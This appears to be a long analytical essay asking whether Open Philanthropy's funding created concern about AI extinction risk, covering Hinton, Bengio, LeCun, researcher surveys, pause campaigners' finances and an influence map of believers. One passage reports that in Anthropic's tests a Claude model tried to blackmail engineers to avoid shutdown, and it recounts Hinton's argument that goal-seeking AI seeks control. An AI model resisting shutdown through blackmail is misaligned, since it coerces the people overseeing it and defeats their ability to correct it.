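Hinton relied on an older idea, essentially the one behind Omohundro's chess robot, that more control helps with almost any goal. Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, recorded his example of a baby who learns to control its mother by repeatedly dropping a spoon for her to pick up. Hinton also argued from evolution that if several AI systems competed, the one best at copying itself would replace the others, whether or not it was kind to people.

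Hinton may have worked out the point about control himself or absorbed it from others, and he could easily have done both, since Omohundro's paper had been out for 15 years. But his reasoning about hardware came from his own research, not from the effective altruists.

### Who influenced Hinton?

Hinton has said that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat" before 2023, but his earlier remarks show that he had at least thought about it. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes a conversation he had with Nick Bostrom at a Royal Society meeting in London. Hinton told Bostrom that he did not expect human-level AI before 2070, and that he was in the hopeless camp because he thought governments would use the technology to terrorize people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton replied that the prospect of discovery was too sweet.

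The reporter then asked him whether anyone could control an AI. He compared it to a child controlling its parents. He said a baby can control its mother because of biological hardwiring, but less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He used nearly the same comparison in his interviews eight years later.

The conversation apparently took place before Open Philanthropy made its first AI grant in August 2015, since Bostrom did not yet know that his institute would receive $1.5 million from Musk. Hinton therefore already doubted that people could control a superior intelligence when Open Philanthropy had no AI program. He was not alarmed, because his estimate of 2070 was 55 years away and he would not live to see it. In 2023 he shortened the estimate to between 5 and 20 years, the same range as Bengio's.

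The people around Hinton had closer ties to Open Philanthropy than he did. In Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024), he said he became acutely aware of the danger at the beginning of 2023. Around March he started talking to others who were scared, including Roger Grosse, a colleague at the University of Toronto, and they encouraged him to go public.

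Grosse was one of the 24 academics in the 2022 round of grants that included Krueger. Good Ventures did not publish the individual amounts, but an equal split would be about $690,000 each. Grosse also works on safety at Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested. In the Future of Life Institute's *Roger Grosse*, he writes that machines smarter than people will probably arrive within a few decades, and that our only hope is to prepare well in advance.

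If Hinton has the order right, his fear came before these conversations, and Grosse and the others affected only his decision to speak. He might well have spoken anyway, since he was ready to retire and wanted to talk without thinking about Google's interests. But that order is his own recollection from a year later, and people who are already worried can help turn a private worry into a firm one. Hinton also talked regularly with his former student Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who was quite concerned himself.

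Hinton had sold his company to Google and did not need grants. Open Philanthropy's $520,000 grant to the University of Toronto for safety research supported another professor, Chris Maddison. The first known gift for Hinton's own work came in January 2026, when Good Ventures gave $700,000 to support his public speaking on AI safety, according to the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026).

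That gift came almost three years after Hinton left Google, so it cannot explain his belief. But it means he no longer passes the test of financial independence, and critics can now fairly call him a grantee. On that occasion, Hinton complained that philanthropists were paying for most AI safety work and that companies put 99% of their money into making models smarter.

Hinton's case is much stronger evidence against the creation claim than Bengio's. He had no financial ties to the funder until 2026, and his doubts about control seem to predate its first AI grant. He also arrived independently at the part of his reasoning that changed his mind. But he described himself as "a kind of latecomer" (The New Yorker), so his full conviction came too late for its timing to show independence.

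### Why LeCun disagreed

LeCun knew the technology as well as Bengio and Hinton did and saw ChatGPT when they did, but he was not alarmed. In January 2026, Goldman still described him as doubting that current systems pose catastrophic risks. If seeing AI improve were enough to convince an expert of these risks, LeCun should have been convinced too.

Hinton says he and LeCun differ mainly over how intelligent AI systems already are. Hinton thinks the systems understand what they say, while LeCun thinks a cat is more intelligent. On LeCun's view, ChatGPT did not bring human-level AI much closer, so he had no reason to shorten his estimate of how long it would take, as Bengio did.

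They also disagree about what a more intelligent machine would want. LeCun told Toronto Life that AI systems will have no drive to preserve themselves unless we build one into them, and that he does not see why we would. Hinton argues that nobody has to build it in, because a system that pursues any goal has reason to stay in control. Later evidence favors Hinton on this narrower point. In tests by Anthropic, its Claude model sometimes tried to blackmail engineers to prevent them from shutting it down, although Anthropic had not designed it to do so. The situations were artificial, and a model trained on human writing may be copying behavior it has read about. But even copied behavior would count against LeCun's claim, because nobody deliberately built it in.

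LeCun has also suggested that the benefits of AI will outweigh its harms. Hinton was not convinced when an interviewer raised this argument, according to the University of Toronto's *Risks of artificial intelligence must be considered as the technology evolves*. But in 2026 Hinton said that only another superintelligence could deal with a rogue one, so their views may be closer than they were.

Open Philanthropy's funding does not explain the split among Bengio, Hinton and LeCun very well. It had paid Bengio and not LeCun, but Hinton had taken no money from it and said that he and Bengio had very similar views of the danger. Income from AI companies is also a poor guide to opinion. LeCun worked for Meta, which has a large stake in AI, and Nick Frosst, Hinton's first employee at Google's Toronto lab, who also thinks language models cannot go rogue, co-founded a company that sells them. But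 the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have warned about extinction while selling similar products.

The split between Hinton and LeCun still leaves room for indirect influence. Two experts who see the same system and draw opposite conclusions are relying on ideas they already had about intelligence and goals. Hinton and LeCun had formed theirs over decades, but a graduate student who started in 2019 had not, so a course or fellowship that explained why machines might seek control could have determined how she interpreted ChatGPT.

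### What surveys of AI researchers show

Famous researchers can say what they like, but most researchers can't. Hinton told Toronto Life that the best thing to do with a good reputation is to squander it. When his colleague David Duvenaud began to specialize in AI safety around 2021, he feared that it would hurt his students' chances of getting jobs and that his own opportunities would disappear. Open Philanthropy's grants had not made worrying about AI risk respectable in his department by then, so other researchers may have shared the worry and kept quiet. An anonymous survey is one way to find out whether they did.

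The longest survey series comes from AI Impacts, a forecasting project that has operated within MIRI. It has asked people who published at leading AI conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and what the long-run outcome will be. Respondents divide 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

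| Year of survey | Responses | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |

Obsolete calls the 2023 survey the largest survey of machine learning researchers on this risk. In a single year, during which ChatGPT came out, the expected date became 13 years earlier, but the median estimate of the danger did not change. Bengio and Hinton became much more worried when their timelines shortened, but the typical respondent seems not to have.

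AI researchers' average risk estimate stayed about the same as Open Philanthropy's AI funding grew, which is evidence against the claim that the funding created their concern. The AI program was tiny in early 2016 and had given hundreds of millions of dollars by 2023. The average estimate in 2023 was 9%, close to the 8% in Bostrom and Müller's earlier survey. The samples and wording differed, so the match could be partly luck, but the surveys give no evidence that grants persuaded researchers to raise their estimates.

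These percentages are rough, however. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and their median answer was 5%. It asked others how likely this was to happen because people could not control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Respondents were apparently reacting to the wording more than reporting a figure they had worked out.

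Only 15% of the researchers invited to the 2023 survey responded. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of those who answered gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. If everyone who didn't respond would have given a lower figure, the true share would be only 6% to 8%. That assumption is extreme, and AI Impacts tried to avoid attracting worried people by revealing little about the questions in its invitation. The true share is probably well above 8%, but nobody knows how far above.

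Even researchers who sincerely answered 5% in the surveys may have had very little conviction, because most respondents had never had to think about the problem. When Bengio was asked in 2023 how many machine learning researchers paid attention to the risk, he guessed, laughing, that the share had gone from 0.1% to perhaps 5%.

Open Philanthropy made a grant for the 2023 survey in addition to its general support for AI Impacts, so the best evidence that ordinary researchers take the danger seriously comes from an organization it funds. This probably did not change the answers much, because most respondents had no connection with Open Philanthropy and AI Impacts published its questions. The funding more plausibly affects which questions people ask. Without a funder interested in extinction, there might have been no large survey about it, and the 5% would have gone unnoticed.

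A university survey of researchers who work on language offers a partial check. In 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, 36% of its 327 main respondents agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only about 5% of eligible researchers took part, and respondents could agree with the statement without expecting human extinction. Samuel Bowman of New York University, who co-wrote the survey, was also among the 24 academics in Open Philanthropy's 2022 round, so the survey is not fully separate from Open Philanthropy either.

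The surveys show that, beyond the famous cases, giving extinction a small but serious probability is an ordinary opinion among AI researchers, and was already one when the funder was still new to the field. They cannot show that many researchers have followed Bengio and Hinton in treating the danger as urgent. They are also nearly useless for judging whether researchers reached their ideas independently, because they include no questions about where respondents' opinions came from.

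The closest evidence on that question is a smaller survey from 2025, in which Severin Field asked 111 AI experts about their views and their knowledge of the main concepts in AI safety. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, Omohundro's point that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps. The least worried experts also tended to know the least about such concepts. Reading the safety literature may make people worried, which would give its funders real influence, but worried people also have more reason to read it. Both happened with Bengio, who became more aware of the danger by reading Russell's book in 2019 and read more four years later because of ChatGPT.

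## Who campaigns for a pause without Open Philanthropy's support?

Open Philanthropy has paid little or nothing to the people who demand a halt to AI development, and some of them regard it as an opponent, so it is hard to attribute their views to its funding. On November 19, 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 of them gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful AI systems on their own. Among them was Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic had set off an online panic in September.

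Five groups do much of this campaigning, alongside MIRI, whose leaders have called for an international halt since about 2023.

| Group | Demand | Main method | Main known source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Ban on superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | Open letters, grants, media | Vitalik Buterin |
| PauseAI | Treaty to pause advanced general-purpose AI | Protests, local groups | Future of Life Institute |
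| PauseAI US | Treaty to pause frontier AI | Protests, lobbying | Individuals, Jaan Tallinn's fund, Future of Life Institute |
| ControlAI | Ban on superintelligence | Briefing legislators | Unclear |
| Stop AI | Permanent ban | Blockades | Unclear |

The Future of Life Institute began with a smaller demand. Its open letter of March 2023, which Bengio signed, asked for a pause of at least six months. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, was not persuaded. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, he asked why the pause should last six months rather than six weeks or six years, and how anyone would know when it was safe to resume. He added that one major human tragedy caused by a generative model might change his mind.

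The institute's October 2025 statement addressed part of this objection by replacing the deadline with conditions. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports it. The signatories included Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, neither of whom is an Open Philanthropy grantee. But signing requires little commitment, and people can sign because they worry about jobs or children.

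### Vitalik Buterin's money

Open Philanthropy has given the Future of Life Institute about $1.9 million in total, including its 2015 contribution to Musk's research program. Buterin's 2021 gift of $665 million was about 350 times that amount. The institute spent $46,192,000 in 2025, including $26,724,000 in grants to other charities, according to its *Finances*. Open Philanthropy's total giving would cover about 15 days of spending at that rate.

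The institute calls Buterin its largest donor by far and says he has no role in its decisions. It refuses money from governments, large technology companies and any company trying to build artificial general intelligence, including Anthropic. Tallinn, a past donor who sits on its five-member board, is the only donor with a say in its decisions. He has also invested in Anthropic, so the institute is not completely separate from people who gain when the company does well.

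The Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* put its net assets at only $5.1 million at the end of 2024. Donors gave it $21,136,620 that year, including $21,050,000 in investments rather than cash. The remaining $86,620 is close to the $85,000 that an earlier edition of the institute's *Finances* gave as its 2024 income from individual and new donors. The institute said there that an endowment had covered the rest of its spending.

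The likely explanation is that a related foundation holds most of what is left of Buterin's gift and returns investments when the institute needs them. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a summary of tax filings, lists a $162,587,667 grant from the institute to establish such an organization, the Lightcone Foundation. Kindora dates the grant to 2025, which can't be right, because it is about six times everything the institute gave away that year. The transfer probably happened before 2023, when the institute's net assets were already down to $11.6 million.

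If this reading is correct, more than 99% of the donations the institute recorded in 2024 came from its own endowment, and so mostly from Buterin. That is strong evidence that the institute is financially independent of Open Philanthropy. Some money has gone the other way, since Kindora lists $161,865 from the institute to Good Ventures for a fellowship program. Critics who object to billionaires paying for worry about AI can still make the same complaint about Buterin.

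### How PauseAI and PauseAI US pay their bills

PauseAI has much less money. Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht in May 2023, according to Longterm Wiki. Its members began by volunteering in their free time, and it became a registered foundation in February 2024.

PauseAI has reported about €715,000 in income since 2023, of which €422,961, or 59%, came from the Future of Life Institute in 2025. In a 2026 appeal for funds, it said that everything it had achieved, across more than 15 countries, had cost under $600,000. The difference may be money it had not yet spent. Coefficient Giving gave about $600,000 to AI safety every 13 hours in 2025. PauseAI said in the same appeal that its money would last until October 2026.

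PauseAI's British branch costs about £100,000 a year, and PauseAI funds it until the middle of 2026, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. Some of Buterin's fortune therefore probably reaches protesters in London through two other organizations. PauseAI UK has told donors that it had only about three months of money left, even at its lowest level of spending.

Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, a separate group. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, she recalled that supporters let her quit her previous job by giving her between about $400 and $10,000 each. The donors were from Giving What We Can, an effective altruist organization whose members pledge part of their income to charity. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund made several small early grants to PauseAI US but gave it nothing in its main 2024 round, and Elmore had only enough money to finish the year.

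A public appeal brought in $100,000, which PauseAI US described as more than a third of what it needed for 2025. Most of that seems to have come from one supporter's bitcoin, worth about $90,000. The next large sum again came from the Future of Life Institute, whose *PauseAI US* (2026) records a recommended grant of $200,000, about 45% of the $440,000 that Elmore expected to spend in a year.

None of this money came from Open Philanthropy, but much of it came from effective altruists. Elmore's first donors had probably heard about her through the movement. Open Philanthropy had been the movement's largest funder for years, so some of them may have learned about AI risk from people it paid, though we can't tell from their gifts how many did.

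### Did Open Philanthropy turn Elmore away to protect Anthropic?

Elmore has written that in 2023 Open Philanthropy gave her "nonsensical reasons" for refusing to explore a pause, as a policy or as something to campaign for. She says she now knows the real reason was to serve Anthropic's interests, and that the staff lied to her to make her drop the idea, but she does not explain how she knows this.

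Her suspicion has some basis, since Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, Karnofsky is married to its president, and a halt to frontier development would have hurt the company badly. But these facts don't prove that the refusal was meant to protect Anthropic, and there are several other possible explanations.

Muehlhauser described Open Philanthropy's general position in late 2024, though he was not responding to Elmore. He wrote that people could not infer its reasons from a decision not to fund someone, and that most of the guesses he had seen were wrong. It often turned down work it thought was good because another funder suited the work better or it had other priorities that quarter. It spent most of its AI money on training people and basic research, and much less on advocacy for specific measures. He added that the leading AI companies were creating enormous risks to humanity, and that senior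 staff at the groups he funded criticized them too rarely.

That would be an odd thing to publish for someone whose job was to shield Anthropic. But his statement is too general to settle Elmore's case. If outsiders can't infer the reason for a refusal, they can't conclude that it was innocent either.

Some possible reasons for the lack of support are mundane. Open Philanthropy usually finds its grants through its own research rather than applications, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Elmore had never raised money before, and she has said that many common sources of charitable funding exclude political organizations like hers. Others in the field doubted the value of her work. In a comment on *Where I am donating in 2024*, someone raising money for a different AI safety project judged PauseAI, and especially PauseAI US, likely to do more harm than good. The commenter was competing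 for the same donors, but a grantmaker with no financial stake could have reached the same opinion.

Tallinn had also invested in Anthropic, yet his fund supported Elmore early on, so a stake in the company did not automatically lead to a refusal. The comparison is imperfect because Tallinn generally leaves the fund's decisions to others, and the fund later passed her over. Still, it suggests that a stake in Anthropic is a weaker predictor of refusal than Elmore thinks.

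### Karnofsky's doubts about demanding a pause

*We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023), an essay from October of that year, is the best record of how a senior person at Open Philanthropy thought about a pause at the time. Karnofsky presented the views as his own and disclosed that he had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours) at between 10% and 90% if people soon built AI that powerful in roughly the current way.

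He also wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause. The pause would cover general improvements to AI systems, the production of chips for large training runs, and research into more efficient algorithms, and he thought it could plausibly last for decades. Such a pause is at least as strict as what most of the protesters ask for.

He doubted whether campaigning would produce that pause rather than a much worse one. If a government banned large training runs while factories kept making chips and researchers kept improving their algorithms, developers could use all the accumulated improvements at once when the ban ended or somebody found a way around it. AI might then advance much faster than it would have without the ban, in a more intense international race. One country might also pause while its researchers move to another, or the rules might depend so heavily on trust that cautious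 people stop and reckless people continue.

Karnofsky guessed that one kind of partial pause, a moratorium passed by Congress with broad public support, would probably be good even if no other country had joined. He expected a pause to do harm if it rested on executive orders that the next president would probably cancel. He had little confidence in either judgment.

Karnofsky preferred to promote responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to stop if its models become too dangerous for its safeguards. He thought that people with very different estimates of the risk could all accept such a promise, and that it would get them used to the idea that some conditions justify stopping. Anthropic already had such a policy. One reader replied that the first half of his essay was very close to their view, and wondered how much Karnofsky's conflicts of interest explained why he didn't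 end up supporting an immediate pause.

That was a fair question, but the argument about partial pauses doesn't depend on who makes it. It gives Open Philanthropy a plausible reason for refusing Elmore that has nothing to do with Anthropic's profits. It is a less convincing reason for funding no pause campaigners, because Karnofsky added in a footnote that at least someone should be trying. He thought people could learn a lot from the attempt, such as how easily campaigners could mobilize the public. By his own reasoning, a small grant to a group like Elmore's would have been a cheap way to learn these things.

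A conflict of interest can also bias judgment without anyone lying. People with friends, family and money at a company may sincerely find the arguments for cooperating with it more convincing. Anthropic seems more likely to have influenced Open Philanthropy this way than through the deliberate deception Elmore describes, and outsiders would find it almost impossible to detect.

### Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic

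Moskovitz and Tuna were among Anthropic's earliest investors, and Moskovitz was a nonvoting observer on its board. According to a New York Times report quoted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026), the couple moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling the shares. Their spokesman, Mike Levine, declined to name the nonprofit. The stake would have been worth billions of dollars when Anthropic went public.

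Moskovitz told the Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing". He said that AI was moving too fast and that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing."

This counts against the idea that he wants Anthropic to win no matter what, since major investors don't usually ask a company to slow down on the day it goes public. His $10 million gift to MIRI earlier in 2026 is stronger evidence against it, because MIRI wants to stop the kind of work Anthropic's value depends on. But both events came about three years after Open Philanthropy turned Elmore away. In 2023 the couple still owned the shares themselves, and he may have changed his mind since.

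Giving the shares away did not completely remove the conflict of interest. If the nonprofit spends the proceeds on causes the donors care about, their philanthropy will have more money when Anthropic does well. That is a weaker temptation than personal profit, and it might hardly affect someone who is already a billionaire, but a campaigner could reasonably ask which nonprofit received the shares.

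### What opposition to the funder proves

Whatever the reason for the refusal, Open Philanthropy's money cannot plausibly explain Elmore's opinion. She left a paid job, carried on after the largest funder in the field refused her, and says she gave up a community that had been like an extended family. Public criticism may also have made a later grant less likely. Muehlhauser says Open Philanthropy has funded hundreds of people who disagree with it on fundamental questions, but one of his critics guessed that publicly attacking Moskovitz or Good Ventures could still count against an applicant.

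Elmore's stance is independent of Open Philanthropy, but she may have first come to worry about AI through people it funded. She organized for effective altruism at Harvard from 2014 to 2020, then studied wild animal welfare at Rethink Priorities, a research group that has received Open Philanthropy grants. She could have encountered the arguments for AI risk in 2014, before Open Philanthropy had an AI program, or in 2019 from someone whose salary it paid.

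The same difficulty applies to her colleagues. Felix De Simone, who lobbies Congress for PauseAI US, organized for effective altruism at the University of Chicago and for climate campaigns. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, has more than four years of experience in technical AI safety research, a field in which Open Philanthropy has long been the largest philanthropic funder.

Opposition to Open Philanthropy would be better evidence that campaigners formed their convictions independently if the two sides disagreed about the danger, but they mostly disagree about what to do. Karnofsky thought there was at least a 10% chance of catastrophe and wanted the world to pause, and Elmore wants people to demand that pause through street protests. Someone like Marta, the invented engineer who learned about AI risk on a course Open Philanthropy paid for, could easily decide that the funder's response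 was too timid.

Hostility to Anthropic also no longer separates the campaigners from everyone else. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. By late 2026, plenty of Coefficient Giving's grantees would have agreed.

### Campaigners from outside effective altruism

Meindertsma is a better case than Elmore. He ran a software company, and he has said that he first became worried after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The book predates Open Philanthropy's AI grants, so its argument did not depend on that money. He put his job on hold to start PauseAI, with no salary from the movement to attract him. He fails on the criterion of time because he started it in 2023, but he does well on money, ideas and stance.

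Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, came from quantitative finance. He compares people who keep quiet about AI to fund managers who copy one another, because a manager who loses money keeps his clients only if everyone else loses money too. His old career gave him no financial reason to worry about AI, but we can't tell from it who persuaded him.

Stop AI's activists are even further from the world of grants. Elmore says she expelled its founders from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law. One of them, Guido Reichstadter, had taken risks for another cause before this one, climbing a bridge in Washington in 2022 to protest for abortion rights. Police arrested him and three others for blocking Anthropic's doors on the day of the share sale, as Pho (2026) reported in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*.

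Four days later, 22-year-old Elliot Callender began a hunger strike outside the same building. He was on his tenth day when Pho (2026) wrote about him on December 2 in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*. A hunger strike is much better evidence of sincerity than a signature on a letter, but no better evidence of where the striker got his ideas. At 22, Callender could not have followed AI risk as an adult without coming across people whom Open Philanthropy had paid.

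Ordinary members are harder to count, because many do not hold the conviction that AI threatens human extinction. Elmore describes PauseAI US as a coalition of people who want a pause for whatever reason. It includes artists worried about copyright, members of the actors' union worried about digital copies of themselves, and climate activists. When someone highly skeptical of extinction asked whether the group had room for such people, she said it did. Longterm Wiki puts support for a pause at roughly 70% of Americans, who surely have an even wider mix of reasons. Very few of them can have been influenced by an Open Philanthropy grant, but not all of them are worried that AI will kill everyone.

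PauseAI itself focuses more closely on catastrophic risk, so its volunteers are more likely to hold the belief. They include lawyers and professional risk managers. It started with unpaid members, and its largest protest, in London, drew about 300 people, a respectable number for a cause that takes up people's free time and offers hardly any jobs. But PauseAI expects to grow mainly through volunteers who persuade people they already know, because research on social movements has found that people usually join after someone they trust has joined. Many volunteers recruited this way could therefore have got the idea from the same few friends.

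## How independent are these people of one another?

After Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic set off the panic of September 2026, Axios pointed out that prominent people had held similar views for years. Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk has put it as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sees a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and publicly backed Coxon, put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%.

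Hubinger, Musk and Amodei have ties to the same circle, so the similar conclusions these four people reached are less independent than they may seem. Hubinger came to Anthropic from MIRI. Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to his followers in 2014, and Amodei once shared a home with Holden Karnofsky, whom the same book helped persuade about AI risk. Only Hinton comes mostly from outside that circle.

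### Who persuaded whom?

The table below sorts the best-known links by how we know about them. "Stated" means the influenced person has said so, and "reported" means somebody else has. "Guessed" means there is a record of contact between two people, or of one reading the other, but no good evidence that it changed anyone's mind.

| From | To | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky says he read Vinge as a teenager | Stated |
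| Yudkowsky | Tallinn | Tallinn credits Yudkowsky's online essays | Stated |
| Bostrom | Musk | Musk recommended the book in August 2014 | Stated in part |
| Hassabis | Musk | Journalists describe a conversation in 2012 | Reported |
| Bostrom, Tallinn | Tegmark | A joint paper in 2005, a joint institute in 2014 | Guessed |
| Yudkowsky | Russell | Russell's 2010 textbook discusses Friendly AI | Guessed |
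| Russell | Bengio | Bengio read a draft of *Human Compatible* in 2019 | Stated |
| Bostrom, Russell | Karnofsky | Karnofsky's 2016 account | Stated |
| Karnofsky | Moskovitz | Moskovitz's thanks in 2024 | Stated |
| Bostrom | Hinton | A conversation in London around 2015 | Guessed |
| Bostrom | Meindertsma | Meindertsma credits the book | Stated |
| Bostrom | Coxon | A newspaper profile says he found the book at school | Reported |

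Musk is an industrialist, Karnofsky a grantmaker, Meindertsma the founder of a protest movement and Coxon a researcher who trained language models, but they all encountered *Superintelligence*, which took much of its argument from Yudkowsky and Omohundro. If the book contains a serious mistake, all four could easily share it.

Musk's other influence was closely connected to the same people. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, spoke at the Singularity Institute's 2010 summit, and Peter Thiel, then one of the institute's main donors, became an early investor in DeepMind.

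Max Tegmark's 2005 paper with Bostrom is weak evidence that Bostrom first interested him in AI. It was about how often natural disasters in space might destroy a planet, so it shows only that they knew each other and shared an interest in catastrophe.

The most important guess in the table is probably the one about Stuart Russell. His textbook discussed Yudkowsky in 2010, so Russell or his co-author, Peter Norvig, had read him by then. But Russell had spent his career on machines that optimize for a goal, and he often quotes Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning. He could have reached his view from his own work and Wiener's alone. If he did, he and Yoshua Bengio belong to a second line of influence that began outside Yudkowsky's circle. If Yudkowsky or Bostrom persuaded him, the views of most of the famous believers before 2023 trace back to the same few writers.

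Even the early warnings are not fully independent of one another. Alan Turing referred his listeners to Samuel Butler, I. J. Good had worked with Turing during the war, and Vernor Vinge built on Good's ideas.

A few people seem to have formed their views outside this chain of influence. Wiener wrote 40 years before Yudkowsky's institute was founded, and Bill Joy dated his alarm to 1998, two years before the founding. Hinton's argument about digital copies came out of his own research. The AI researchers who answered Bostrom and Vincent Müller's survey may include many more, but nobody asked them how they had reached their estimates.

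This map weakens the claim that Open Philanthropy's funding created concern about AI risk, because Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and Russell were convinced before the money arrived.

The map helps defenders less with people who arrived later, since someone with a grant may have told them what to read. It also weakens a popular form of the independence reply, that people *keep* reaching this conclusion. If most of them reached it by reading one another, only a few reached it independently.

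### How many witnesses are there?

Philosophers and political theorists have studied a similar problem in voting. If each juror has a 60% chance of being right and their errors are unrelated, the majority of an 11-person jury is right about 75% of the time, and the majority of a 101-person jury about 98%. But if all 101 copy their opinion from the same newspaper, and the newspaper is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right 60% of the time.

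Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, showed that opinions can depend on one another statistically even when people form them in complete isolation, because the same things in their surroundings affect them all. Two doctors who have never met will tend to make the same mistake if the hospital sends them both the same mislabeled X-ray. The X-ray is a common source, as is anything else that pushes several people's opinions in the same direction, such as a book, a teacher or a striking event.

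We can correct for this by asking whether the opinions are independent given their common source. The two doctors may well read the same X-ray separately and carefully. But consulting a hundred more doctors would only tell us more about what that X-ray seems to show, not whether the hospital sent the right one.

Bengio and Hinton both shortened their timelines for human-level AI after seeing the same language models. They could have done so without talking to each other, but if those models gave a misleading impression of how close it is, both men would be wrong for the same reason.

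A formula from survey statistics gives a rough sense of how much this matters. Suppose that *n* people each estimate some quantity. Their errors all have the same variance, *σ*², and the errors of any two people have correlation *ρ*, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the group's average is then:

*σ*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*

With *m* people whose errors are unrelated, the variance would be *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people who would be as informative as the actual group:

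*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Ten people with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent witnesses. With a correlation of 0.1, they count as 10/1.9, or about 5.3. Adding more people of the same kind soon adds little, because the effective number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, even a hundred people count as slightly less than two.

These correlations are illustrative. Nobody has measured how strongly the errors of AI risk believers are correlated, and it's hard to see how anyone could, since we don't yet know who is in error. The formula also uses the same correlation for every pair, which is clearly wrong here, because Karnofsky is much closer to Bostrom than Hinton is to Joy.

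If ten people's errors have a correlation of 0.5, an eleventh person from the same circle raises the effective number of independent witnesses from 1.82 to 1.83. Someone whose errors are unrelated to theirs would raise it to about 2.8, provided we gave that person's estimate proper weight. Another person who reached the concern independently, as Wiener did, would therefore add more evidence than any number of new readers of *Superintelligence*.

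The independence of two people's opinions also depends on what we use them to show. Tallinn and Musk learned about the danger from the same small circle, so their opinions are poor independent evidence of it. But that circle didn't depend on Open Philanthropy's money, so both men are good examples of people the funder did not persuade. Conversely, two students might weigh quite different arguments in courses taught by different teachers but paid for by the same funder.

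### How much can famous exceptions prove?

Another problem with the usual list of independent believers is that defenders of AI safety put people on it *because* they are independent. Hinton comes up often in this debate because he was famous and didn't need a grant. People rarely mention a typical junior researcher whose salary comes from Open Philanthropy.

Exceptions like Hinton would probably exist even if the critics were mostly right. Suppose there are 230 well-known people who worry about AI risk, and money has shaped the field so much that each has only a 1% chance of being free of its influence. The chance that at least one of them is free of it is 1 − 0.99²³⁰, or about 90%. If such a person exists, anyone who looks hard enough will find them and write about them as an exception.

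So let's say that we would find famous, unfunded believers with probability 0.9 if money made most of the concern, and with probability 1.0 if it did not. Someone who starts out thinking that the two possibilities are equally likely, and then learns that such believers exist, should update as follows:

(0.5 × 1.0) / (0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.53

Her confidence that money did not create most of the concern rises from 50% to about 53%. These numbers are also only illustrative. Someone who thinks exceptions would be rare in a field created by money could replace 0.9 with 0.5, which would give 67%. But a figure much lower than 0.5 seems hard to defend, because a wealthy funder can't stop people such as retired professors from worrying.

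Choosing people without knowing their history would be much more informative. Suppose one name were drawn at random from a complete list of believers. If money produced most of the concern, perhaps 30% of the people on the list would have no connection to that money, and if it didn't, perhaps 80% would. Drawing one unconnected person would then raise the probability that money didn't produce most of the concern from 50% to 0.8/1.1, or about 73%. Bostrom and Müller's survey therefore deserves some weight, although it was small, because they did not choose invitees by their views on extinction.

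Critics' evidence is also selective. The Politico investigation followed salaries that Open Philanthropy supported, so the people it found were naturally Open Philanthropy's grantees. Their presence in Washington does not show whether Open Philanthropy created the concern about AI risk or merely agreed with it, because a funder that gives away hundreds of millions of dollars would have grantees there in either case.

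### Was Jacob Coxon an alarmed insider?

Coxon shows how hard it can be to classify even one person. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, said he quit "in alarm at what he saw" over three years at the lab, though he had spent most of that time at OpenAI and had joined Anthropic in May. The headline of Time's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (Booth, 2026) continued, "Now He's Afraid It Could Kill Us". Readers could easily conclude that an ordinary engineer had been frightened by what he saw inside two AI companies. If so, he would be an excellent independent witness.

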